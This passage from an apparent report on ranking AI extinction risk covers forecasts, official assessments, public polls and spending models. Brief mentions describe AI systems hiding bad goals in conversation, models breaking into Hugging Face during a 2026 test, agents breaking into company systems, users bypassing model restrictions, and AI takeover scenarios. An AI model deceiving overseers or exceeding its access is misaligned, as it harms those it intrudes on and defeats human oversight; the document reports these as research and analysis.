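Defenders of the argument have several replies. Carlsmith claims in his fourth step that "some" systems will seek power, so the danger would remain even if most behaved as well as Thorstad expects. A refusal in a chat is also weak evidence, because a system with bad goals would have reason to hide them, as Richard Ngo and Adam Bales point out in work that Thorstad cites. The models that broke into Hugging Face during a test in 2026 show that capable systems can overstep limits when they act, whatever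 they say in conversation, though a break-in is still very far from an attempt to take over the world.

Thorstad shows that the power-seeking argument has gaps, but an outcome can be likely even if nobody has found a good proof of it. People who based a high estimate mainly on that argument should lower their estimate, though he doesn't say by how much.

### Deaths with two causes

Some dangers from AI do not depend on power-seeking. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) counts accidents and misuse, including the use of AI to make biological weapons, as one of two main ways AI could cause extinction. Ord has separate entries for AI whose goals do not match human ones and for engineered pandemics, so he would presumably put a terrorist's AI-designed virus under pandemics, while Swoboda and colleagues would put it under AI.

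A 2025 FRI study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, can show how much this choice matters. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked how the answer would change in thirteen scenarios in which large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, had gained particular abilities.

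The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent when the experts assumed that an AI had matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of solving problems in laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

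To turn these probabilities into expected deaths, suppose that such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average, which is the central figure that *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses for an epidemic started by a lone attacker. Human-caused epidemics would then kill an expected 7,500 people a year without the new AI ability (0.3 percent of 2.5 million) and 37,500 with it, an increase of 30,000. Suppose also that AI causes 20,000 expected deaths a year in other ways and nuclear war causes 30,000 (both figures are invented).

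| Where the added 30,000 deaths go | AI | Human-caused epidemics | Nuclear war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics | 20,000 | 37,500 | 30,000 | 87,500 |
| AI | 50,000 | 7,500 | 30,000 | 87,500 |
| Both | 50,000 | 37,500 | 30,000 | 117,500 |

AI ranks last if the added deaths are counted under epidemics, but first if they are counted under AI, in which case epidemics rank last. The forecasts haven't changed, and the world is equally dangerous in all three rows. Counting the added deaths under both makes the total 30,000 too high.

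A ranking can count those 30,000 deaths under both AI and pandemics, as long as it doesn't present the sum as the total risk. The deaths would require both the new AI ability and someone able to start an epidemic. Epidemiologists face the same problem with smokers who worked with asbestos, because a single case of lung cancer may have needed both exposures.

The protective measures overlap too. In another scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and the median expert's estimate rose to 1.25 percent. It fell back to 0.4 percent if AI companies stopped users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The first measure regulates AI and the second biotechnology, so the reduction in risk can't be credited to either field alone.

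All these estimates are highly uncertain. Righetti, who considered only lone attackers and very small groups, estimated that AI help with laboratory work and planning would raise expected deaths from 2,000 a year to 14,000. His 90 percent range for the higher figure was 1,200 to 305,000. The six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his work gave a median estimate of 8,000. A 2024 review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, concluded that existing studies were at an early stage and often speculative.

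### How the forecasts have done so far

By mid-2025, the outcomes were known for 38 short-range questions from the 2022 tournament, on nuclear and biological weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall.

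Both superforecasters and experts underestimated progress in AI. Longterm Wiki reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the AI outcomes that occurred, and experts gave 24.6 percent. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had found the same tendency in forecasting contests that began in 2021. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, recounts that actual scores on a mathematics test were in "the far right tail" of what participants thought possible. It also reports that superforecasters underestimated progress the most, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts did.

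The same thing happened in the study of biological risk. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about what AI would help people do. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus, randomly assigning them to use either the internet alone or the internet and LLMs from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

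| Novices who completed all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work, but their predictions were furthest from the result. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI. If the two groups were about equal in size, five people succeeded in one and four in the other. The experiment is also weak evidence about the more capable models that companies have released since.

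Together, these checks suggest that people underestimate how quickly AI will pass tests and may overestimate how much passing them changes in practice. Estimates of catastrophe depend on both judgements, so the checks don't show whether those estimates are too low or too high.

The survey by Parry and colleagues also casts doubt on the predicted fivefold increase in epidemic risk. The experts had said that the risk would rise to 1.5 percent if AI matched the virologists, and AI had done so by the time of the survey. Yet the survey's respondents still gave a median of 0.3 percent for 2028, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two groups of respondents differed, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that people may not adopt the risk estimate they said they would once the condition is met.

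Learning the laboratory results changed opinions only a little. The median risk estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent among the 65 people who answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Among the most accurate forecasters, the median fell from 0.18 to 0.10 percent.

None of these checks can validate a forecast for 2100, because the 38 questions covered at most three years and none was about human survival. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, so their records give no strong reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for extinction from AI to the experts' 3 percent. A forecaster who was right about a test score in 2025 has shown some understanding of AI progress, which is relevant to the early steps of Carlsmith's argument but is little help in judging the later ones.

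### Which comparisons hold up

The best-supported comparison is between natural pandemics and the risks from AI and engineered pathogens. Natural pandemics are very unlikely to cause extinction, because humanity has survived them throughout its long history. There is no similar record for AI or engineered pathogens, so it is reasonable to worry about them more, even without a precise estimate.

Forecasters also consistently rank AI above nuclear war as a cause of extinction. The ratio is about five to one in both the Oxford survey and the tournament, and a hundred to one in Ord's book. If forecasters exaggerated all risks alike, this order would not change. A mistake about AI alone, such as too much confidence in the power-seeking argument, could reverse the order in the survey and the tournament, but only if it inflated the AI estimates more than fivefold. An error that large is possible,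 since the experts' estimate for AI is eight times the superforecasters'.

The ranking is much less clear for disasters that fall short of extinction. The Oxford participants thought nuclear war and engineered pandemics were each twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people. The superforecasters in the tournament thought AI was more than twice as likely as engineered pathogens to kill a tenth of humanity. Either result could reverse depending on whether AI-assisted epidemics are counted as AI disasters or as engineered pandemics.

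Exact ratios between these risks deserve little trust, even where the estimates rank them in the same order. In the Oxford survey, AI is 2.5 times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause extinction, while the superforecasters' estimates make it 38 times as likely. Ord's figures for existential catastrophe give a ratio of three.

A comparison is easier to defend when the same people estimate the risk of the same event with and without a protective measure. The biosecurity experts may have been wrong about the yearly risk of an epidemic by a factor of ten. If they were wrong by the same factor in each scenario, their answers would still imply that the two safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds.

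## Where do official risk assessments and the public place AI?

### The American assessment

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the government to assess these dangers together. The Secretary of Homeland Security must give Congress a report with expert estimates of the total catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, and a forecast of whether that risk will rise or fall significantly in the next 10. The report must also estimate the risk from each of the most worrying threats separately, but only "where reasonably feasible and credible", a condition that doesn't apply to the estimates of total risk.

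The first report was due by 23 December 2023, and the Secretary must send Congress another every ten years. The department and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which organises disaster relief, asked for help from a research centre that the think tank RAND runs for the department. The centre's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews the unclassified research on six dangers. RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) presented the work as new on 31 October 2024, ten months after the deadline. The assessment is official in that the government commissioned it to meet a legal duty, but its conclusions do not necessarily reflect the department's opinion.

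The assessment takes the Act's "emerging technologies" to mean AI. Synthetic biology, the other obvious candidate, appears under pandemics.

| Danger | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk over the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain; depends on human decisions | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Probably rising, by an unknown amount |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so | Rising |
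| Severe climate change | Below 1% for warming of more than 4 °C | Good for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades and tipping points | Rising |
| Pandemics | No figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered diseases | Rising |
| Asteroids and comets | An object 3 km wide hits about once in 10 million years | Geological record and telescopes | Constant or falling |
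| Supervolcanoes | About one supereruption in 15,000 years | Good on whether eruptions happen, weaker on when, where and with what global effects | Constant |

Only the two natural hazards at the bottom, supereruptions and asteroid strikes, have a rate that can be converted into the 30-year estimate Congress wanted. One supereruption every 15,000 years gives a chance of about 0.2 percent in 30 years, and the chance of a 3-kilometre asteroid strike is about 0.0003 percent. The asteroid would be more likely than a supereruption to end the human species, because it could wreck ecosystems all over the planet. Humans have already survived supereruptions, most recently at Taupō in New Zealand 26,000 years ago, though they did not then depend on a world grain trade. Ash from an ancient eruption at Yellowstone covered almost all of what is now the western United States.

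Willis and colleagues expect the danger from asteroids to stay level or fall because astronomers are getting better at finding them and engineers have begun to test ways to deflect them. There is no credible way to prevent a supereruption and no organised international effort to watch for one.

Estimates of the probability of nuclear war vary so widely that they hardly narrow it down. According to the assessment, the true probability cannot be known because it depends on what a few leaders decide. AI has the same problem, but the consequences of nuclear war are better understood. Physicists know what a nuclear weapon does to a city, and researchers have studied the indirect effects more thoroughly than those of many other global catastrophes, whereas nobody has observed anything like an AI takeover. The assessment gives little reason to think that experts know more about the likelihood of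 nuclear war than about that of an AI catastrophe.

Willis and colleagues set a high threshold for counting climate change as a global catastrophe. They regard warming of 2 °C as likely, and as catastrophic for some localities and regions but not for the world as a whole. In their view, only warming above 4 °C could be a global catastrophe. A reader who counted many separate regional disasters as one global catastrophe would rank climate change much higher on the same evidence.

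### Which risks are rising

Willis and colleagues conclude that global catastrophic risk as a whole has been increasing and will probably go on increasing for a decade. They give reasons for each danger:

- Countries are adding to their nuclear stockpiles and developing new kinds of weapon, while tension between the great powers makes new arms control agreements harder to reach.
- Greenhouse gases are still accumulating, some of the warming from past emissions has yet to arrive, and governments' actions fall well short of their goals.
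- Biotechnology is making it easier to create a biological weapon, and people travel more and come into contact with unfamiliar pathogens more often.

The case that pandemic risk is rising is less firm than the table suggests. Outbreaks may become larger and more frequent, but vaccines, treatments and detection methods are also improving, and Willis and colleagues say it is unclear how much the overall risk is increasing.

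Their position on AI is less clear. In a table of trends, they mark the risk as increasing because the technology is advancing. In the accompanying text, they name only the other three dangers as increasing and say the uncertainties about AI are too large to determine the change with any confidence. A page later, they write that the trend "suggests increased risk from AI" but that its pace and limits are deeply uncertain. They seem to lean towards an increase without knowing how large it will be. They also say that international agreement on rules for AI and better techniques for making it safe could reduce the risk.

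That judgement dates from 2024, and AI has advanced a great deal since. The law does not require another assessment until December 2033. A ten-year cycle suits supervolcanoes, because the risk they pose changes little in that time, but Congress could pass or reject several major AI laws between one official assessment and the next.

### Why RAND gave no probability for AI

The 2022 forecasting tournament showed that people will estimate the probability of extinction from AI when asked. Willis and colleagues knew of such methods but decided not to rely on them. They argue that careful questioning of experts can substitute for missing data in some fields, but would probably be inadequate for risks that are very new or very poorly understood. They would have low confidence in any probability for such a risk "for the foreseeable future", whatever its source.

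Their second objection, which would apply even if the numbers were better, is that a single figure for each risk would hide more than it showed. People multiply probability by consequence mainly to compare risks, and these six come from very different processes. Supervolcanoes and asteroids are rare natural events with a geological record. People have lived with the dangers of pandemics, nuclear war and climate change for decades or centuries, and those dangers are now changing. AI is new and has not yet caused a catastrophe.

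Willis and colleagues asked the same questions about every danger: how the harm would come about, how bad it could be, what could be done, and how good the evidence is. Researchers call this a storyline approach because it follows a chain of events from cause to damage. It is useful because it shows where someone could break the chain. Their example is a severe solar storm, which could knock out electricity grids. People could depend less on electricity, and engineers could shield the equipment or shut it down when a warning comes. Power companies could keep spare transformers, which take a long time to build, and governments could store enough food to last until power returned.

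Congress asked in the Act for an estimate of the total risk over 30 years, but Willis and colleagues do not list it among the tasks they took on. Their reasons for leaving out probabilities are good, but a department with a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend on each danger, so its officials will rank the risks whether or not they write down a number. Without published estimates, nobody outside the department can check how they did this.

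The assessment charts risks by how far their consequences would spread and how good the evidence is, but does not rank them. Small asteroids and hurricanes made worse by climate change do regional damage and are well understood, so FEMA could start planning for them with its existing methods. AI appears twice, once for its effects on existing risks and once for artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose goals do not match human ones. AGI means a system about as capable as a human at most intellectual tasks. Willis and colleagues write that people can describe threats such as AGI only through scenarios.

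#### Harm without mass death

The forecasters' rankings mostly count deaths, but Willis and colleagues use four kinds of consequence: deaths, damage to ecosystems, instability in society, and a loss of human capability. This choice matters more for AI than for any other danger on their list. They first describe how AI could worsen nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They then describe how it could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, and how people could lose control over their own affairs. Counting only deaths would miss most of this second group.

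The assessment also considers net risk, the danger that remains after subtracting a technology's benefits and the effect of any precautions. Asteroids and supervolcanoes have no benefits, so a government loses nothing by removing the threat. AI might help to design vaccines, spot asteroids or cut emissions, so a measure that slowed it down could leave some of the other five dangers larger than they would otherwise be. The assessment does not try to determine whether AI raises or lowers the total risk.

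Anyone ranking the six entries would first have to decide where to count deaths that AI causes by making the other dangers worse.

#### No plan for the aftermath

The assessment lists measures against each danger in four groups: making the event less likely, interrupting it, limiting the damage, and recovering afterwards. A government can prepare for nuclear war with shelters and stores of food, and for a pandemic with faster vaccine development. For AI, every measure on the list belongs to the first two groups:

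- building systems that are safe, secure and trustworthy
- pausing development until safety procedures exist
- keeping people in charge of decisions in high-risk fields
- watching how systems perform after release, and keeping the ability to change or withdraw them

Willis and colleagues enter "not applicable" for AI under recovery, because the ways in which a disaster might happen are too uncertain. AI is also the only one of the six risks for which they find only policy and research options against the catastrophic risk, and no technical or logistical ones.

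They may have given up on recovery too soon. By their own account, AI would do much of its damage through pandemics, wars and infrastructure failures. A country that had stored food and medicine would cope better with any of these, whatever AI's part in causing them. The entry makes sense for a complete and permanent loss of control over AI, since no government would be left to run the relief effort, but it makes little sense for the smaller disasters, which most forecasters consider more likely.

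### The British risk register

The British government scores risks numerically in its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. The register covers emergencies that could seriously disrupt the United Kingdom, from floods to attacks on the electricity grid. For each one, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the event, excluding highly unlikely versions. They then score the scenario's likelihood and impact, each from 1 to 5, and place it on a grid.

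| Score | Likelihood of the scenario | Deaths in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 |

The impact score combines deaths with other harms, such as economic cost and damage to public services. Likelihood is assessed over five years for accidents and natural events and over two years for deliberate attacks.

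In the 2025 edition, a pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, making it one of the most serious entries on the grid. Nuclear dangers are spread over several entries, including an accident at a civil nuclear site and a large attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. Officials rate these as less likely than a pandemic. AI has no entry of its own. In the 2023 edition, the government explained that it regarded AI as a "chronic" risk, one that builds up over years, as climate change does. Such risks do not fit a method designed for sudden events.

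The register therefore doesn't show that officials consider AI a smaller risk than a nuclear accident. An official who thought AI had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, but almost none before 2030, could not record that view on this grid. The register may also cover some of AI's effects under other names, since it includes cyberattacks and terrorism, which AI could make easier.

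The register also gives every event that kills more than 1,000 people the same top score for deaths, so its scale does not distinguish a very bad epidemic from human extinction. The pandemic scenario in the 2023 edition involved up to 840,000 deaths, a little over 1 percent of the British population. That is enough for the top score, though it is far below the forecasting tournament's threshold of 10 percent of humanity.

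### The World Economic Forum's survey

The *Global Risks Report* is probably the risk ranking that company boards and newspapers cite most often. Its publisher is the World Economic Forum, which organises the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos. For the 2026 edition, more than 1,300 people from business, government, universities and civil society rated the severity of 33 risks over the next two and ten years. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten, the largest rise of any risk between the two lists. Extreme weather, biodiversity loss, critical changes to the Earth's natural systems, and misinformation ranked above it in the ten-year list.

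This survey measures perceptions, so respondents don't have to estimate a probability or a number of deaths, and nobody checks later whether they were right. The Forum also sets a low threshold, counting anything that would harm a significant share of the world's economy, population or natural resources as a global risk. "Adverse outcomes" could therefore mean widespread unemployment as easily as extinction. A respondent may well have put AI near the top for reasons unrelated to the danger that the signatories of the 2023 statement had in mind.

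The jump from 30th to 5th is still informative, because the same people rated the same item both times. They regard AI as a problem for the 2030s, which may explain why it ranks so low in exercises with a short horizon, including the British register. This belief is also a difficulty for anyone who wants a law soon, because legislatures that are short of time tend to deal first with the problems their members expect first.

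### What the public fears most

AI ranks lower in public polls than in most expert rankings. In 2023 YouGov asked which dangers were likely to cause human extinction. Nuclear war came first, chosen by 55 percent of respondents, while 38 percent chose climate change and 17 percent chose AI. These figures total more than 100 percent, so respondents could evidently choose more than one danger.

In September 2023 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank, asked 3,242 American adults to choose the single most concerning threat to humanity from a list of five. *Americans More Concerned about Threats at Home Than Abroad*, by El Baz and Park, reports that 37 percent chose nuclear war, 30 percent climate change, 16 percent a pandemic and 14 percent AI. Very few chose the fifth, a deadly asteroid. The margin of error was 2 percentage points, so the order of pandemics and AI could easily be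 reversed.

In an open-ended question for *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), the think tank Rethink Priorities asked British adults to name the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Climate change came up most often. AI came up far less, about as often as natural disasters such as storms and earthquakes, which 10 percent named.

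| | YouGov, 2023 | Chicago Council, 2023 | Rethink Priorities, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Likely causes of extinction, several answers | Most concerning threat to humanity, one answer from a list | Three likeliest causes of extinction, no list |
| Nuclear war | 55% | 37% | 42% |
| Climate change | 38% | 30% | 58% |
| Pandemic | – | 16% | 37% |
| AI | 17% | 14% | 9% |

The nuclear figure in the last column includes other weapons of mass destruction. Rethink Priorities considers its ranking similar to the one YouGov found in 2023. AI is well behind in both, but nuclear war and climate change switch places. These polls differ in country, date and question, so nobody can attribute any single difference in their results to the question alone.

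Still, it is not surprising that AI scores lowest in polls where people have to think of it themselves. Schoolbooks and films have taught several generations to connect nuclear weapons with the end of the world. Far fewer people will have made that connection with AI before being polled, though some others would select it from a list. Even AI researchers rarely named existential risk when University College London asked them an open question.

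#### One choice or several

A limit on the number of answers can move a danger from the bottom of a ranking to the top without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 100 people hold the following views (the example is invented):

- 45 people fear nuclear war most, then AI, then climate change, then a pandemic.
- 40 people fear climate change most, then AI, then a pandemic, then nuclear war.
- 15 people fear a pandemic most, then nuclear war, then climate change, then AI.

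| | If each person names one danger | If each person names two |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 45 | 60 |
| Climate change | 40 | 40 |
| Pandemic | 15 | 15 |
| AI | 0 | 85 |

Nobody chooses AI when each person gives one answer, but it comes first by a wide margin when each gives two, because so many people put it second. A headline writer could accurately report either that no one is most afraid of AI or that AI is the public's most widely shared fear.

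The Chicago Council's results for each party suggest that something like this happens in practice. Half of the Democrats chose climate change, and 7 percent chose AI. Among Republicans, half chose nuclear war, 22 percent chose AI and only 9 percent chose climate change. Because respondents could give only one answer, the results cannot show whether Republicans worry more about AI than Democrats do or whether Democrats simply put climate change first.

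Answers in the same survey also differed depending on whether people rated each threat or chose the worst one. When asked about threats to the United States one at a time, 82 percent of Democrats called climate change critical, but only 50 percent picked it as the most concerning threat to humanity. One question was about the country and the other about the whole world, but a gap that large would be expected if many people consider several dangers critical and can name only one as the worst.

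#### Polls on the 2023 statement

People express much more concern about AI when pollsters ask whether they agree with the 2023 statement. In one poll, 70 percent of American voters agreed with it. About 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did.

These percentages are compatible with the 17, 14 and 9 percent in the other polls. A person can agree that AI should be a priority and think the same of pandemics, nuclear war and a dozen other problems, because agreeing doesn't require ranking them. Some survey respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. And people can agree without thinking extinction is likely, as Schneier did when he signed.

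Rethink Priorities polled American adults on the exact wording of the Center for AI Safety's statement on 2 and 3 June 2023, days after it was published. Elsey and Moss, who ran the poll, found the answers consistent with their earlier survey, in which Americans favoured regulating AI and even pausing some kinds of development. They also estimated that most American adults do not actively worry about AI's negative effects, but people can support precautions against risks they rarely think about, as they do with fire regulations.

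Agreement with the statement suggests that voters would not object to a law on AI, but AI's low place in a forced choice suggests that few of them would demand one or punish a legislator who let it fail. An advocate can therefore make AI look like a leading public concern by quoting only the 70 percent, and an opponent can make it look like a fringe one by quoting only the 9 percent.

These polls all date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents broke into the systems of real companies in 2026 and before some of the laboratories' own leaders called for a slower pace. They are better evidence of how a question's wording changes AI's ranking than of where the public would rank it now.

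### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Some critics of the 2023 statement fear that people's capacity for concern is limited. They argue that newspapers and politicians who talk about extinction will pay less attention to harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions about loans or jobs, and that companies will welcome this shift.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The researchers registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society, or described its benefits. The researchers then measured how worried participants were about different risks from AI.

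The catastrophic headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms, contrary to the critics' view. Whatever they had read, participants were much more concerned about the immediate risks than about the existential ones, which fits the AI researchers' priorities.

The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the critics' claim, that hearing about one danger makes a person care less about another. They provide little evidence about whether extinction risk takes time and space away from other issues in parliament and the press. Participants, like poll respondents, could express strong concern about every risk at once, but a newspaper has one front page and a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hearings. To find out whether other issues lose out, researchers would have to count articles, hearings and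 bills over several years. The experiments could also miss an effect that builds up slowly, because reading a few headlines in a survey is a much weaker influence than months of news coverage.

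## Does a higher rank justify more spending or stricter law?

An extra billion dollars does not always do the most good against the largest danger. To compare two measures, a government can divide the harm that each is expected to prevent by its cost:

value for money = (cut in the chance of the disaster × deaths if it happens) ÷ cost

Suppose a government has one programme available against each of two dangers (all the figures are invented).

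| | Danger P | Danger Q |
|---|---|---|
| Chance over the next decade | 2% | 0.5% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1 billion | 400 million |
| Expected deaths | 20 million | 2 million |
| Cost of the programme | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| Chance with the programme | 1.999% | 0.49% |
| Expected deaths averted | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Expected deaths averted per $1 billion | 1,000 | 20,000 |

If danger P is ten times larger than danger Q, but a billion dollars does twenty times as much good against Q, the government should start with Q. After that, Q may no longer be the better choice, because a second programme against the same danger usually achieves less than the first.

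Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, give an example of such diminishing returns. In their example, an engineered disease has a 10 percent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratory research would halve the first chance, and a network that tests wastewater for new pathogens would halve the second. Whichever measure comes first cuts the total risk by half a percentage point, and the other cuts it by only a quarter of a point.

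The formula also applies to laws, but their cost includes everything that people and companies give up by obeying them. A ban that costs the government almost nothing may still have a far higher total cost than a research programme.

### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Many arguments for spending more on catastrophic risks appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments cannot use this argument, because it would justify policies for which voters would remove them from office. If the loss of future generations outweighed everything else, a government ought to cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. It might also build underground colonies whose residents would be trained to restart civilisation and live permanently cut off from everyone else.

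They therefore count only the deaths that a catastrophe would cause in the near term, and value them as American agencies already do when regulating roads or pollution. The agencies use the value of a statistical life, based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $11.8 million to avoid one expected death. Economists estimate what people will pay by asking them, or by observing how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

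Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics with his estimate of a 5 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war over 100 years. That estimate is fifty times his figure for a nuclear war that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The three figures combined give a 17 percent risk over the century, which would mean that an American alive today has about a 1 percent chance of dying in a global catastrophe within a decade, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

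Against this they propose a ten-year programme of vaccine research, better protective equipment, monitoring of waste water, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. Its benefits, on their most cautious assumptions, work out as follows:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Risk of a global catastrophe in ten years | 1.85% |
| Cut in that risk from the whole programme | 0.1 percentage points |
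| American lives saved, on average | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million each | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, discounted at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Cost of the programme | under $400 billion |

About 80 percent of the benefit would go to Americans already alive. Under assumptions Shulman and Thornley find more realistic, including a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

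The weakest number is the estimate of how much the programme would cut risk. To defend it, they ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one of every 1,000. They call this a low bar. If the total risk is 1.85 percent, the programme would have to remove only about a twentieth of it. But if the true risk were a tenth as large, the programme would have to remove more than half.

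The case is much stronger for some parts of the programme than for others. Pandemic measures account for about $300 billion of the $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise, and the damage from COVID-19 alone could justify them, without any forecast of an unprecedented event. One estimate puts that damage at $16 trillion for the United States. If a pandemic that bad comes once a century, cutting the yearly risk by a fifth is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost each year.

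AI accounts for more than half of the risk in their calculation but at most $10 billion of the cost. On the cautious assumptions above, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That is a very small reduction, but nobody knows how to test whether a research programme has achieved it.

### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

The economist Charles Jones reaches much larger sums for AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) as people stayed at home and businesses closed. If Americans gave up that much to limit a 0.3 percent risk, he suggests, they might reasonably give up a similar amount to reduce a risk from AI that many experts think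 is at least as large.

Jones does not claim that 4 percent was the right amount, and he points out that the pandemic was short. A weakness of the comparison that matters more for AI is that people in 2020 could see the disease spreading and knew that keeping apart would slow it, while no comparable measure exists against a loss of control over AI.

His model does not depend on the pandemic. It describes a person who divides their income between consumption and safety. Consumption makes life better now, while safety spending raises the chance of being alive to enjoy the future. The person should keep moving money into safety until the last dollar does equal good in either use. Jones rearranges that condition into a formula:

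s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

The share of income that should go to safety, s, is roughly the effectiveness of safety spending times the risk times the value of life. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent, and Jones considers 0.01 a plausible minimum. He assumes a risk of 1 percent. The value of life, measured in years of consumption, is $10 million divided by average yearly consumption of $56,000, or about 180. The product of 0.01, 0.01 and 180 is 0.018, so a person should spend about 1.8 percent of their income on safety.

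For the full model, Jones assumes that the danger arrives once, after ten years, and that spending can remove at most half of it. He also assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which would lower the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. He then changes one assumption at a time:

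| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
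| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

It makes sense to spend less on reducing a risk when the spending works poorly, because it achieves little, and also when it works very well, because a smaller amount is enough.

Under Jones's rule of thumb, a society should spend nothing on reducing a risk if the product of three numbers is below 1. The numbers are the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years until the danger arrives, and the value of the lives at stake in the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. His main assumptions give 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were one-fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6.

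The forecasts from the 2022 tournament fall on both sides of this threshold. If the risk is spread evenly up to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for extinction from AI is about 0.05 percent per decade, and the experts' 3 percent is about 0.4 percent per decade. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, the superforecasters' figure would justify no spending, while the experts' figure would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year.

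Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk between 0 and 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent. These shares depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not the odds that a real government should spend the money. The average isn't a recommendation either, since a government must set one budget without knowing which run is closest to reality.

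Today's small budgets may be worthwhile even where Jones's formula gives a result of zero. He assumes that the first billion dollars buys only slightly more safety than the next. If a few cheap measures work unusually well, a government should pay for those anyway. Jones told Gilson (2026) in an interview that he couldn't name the exact amount but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

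### Current spending

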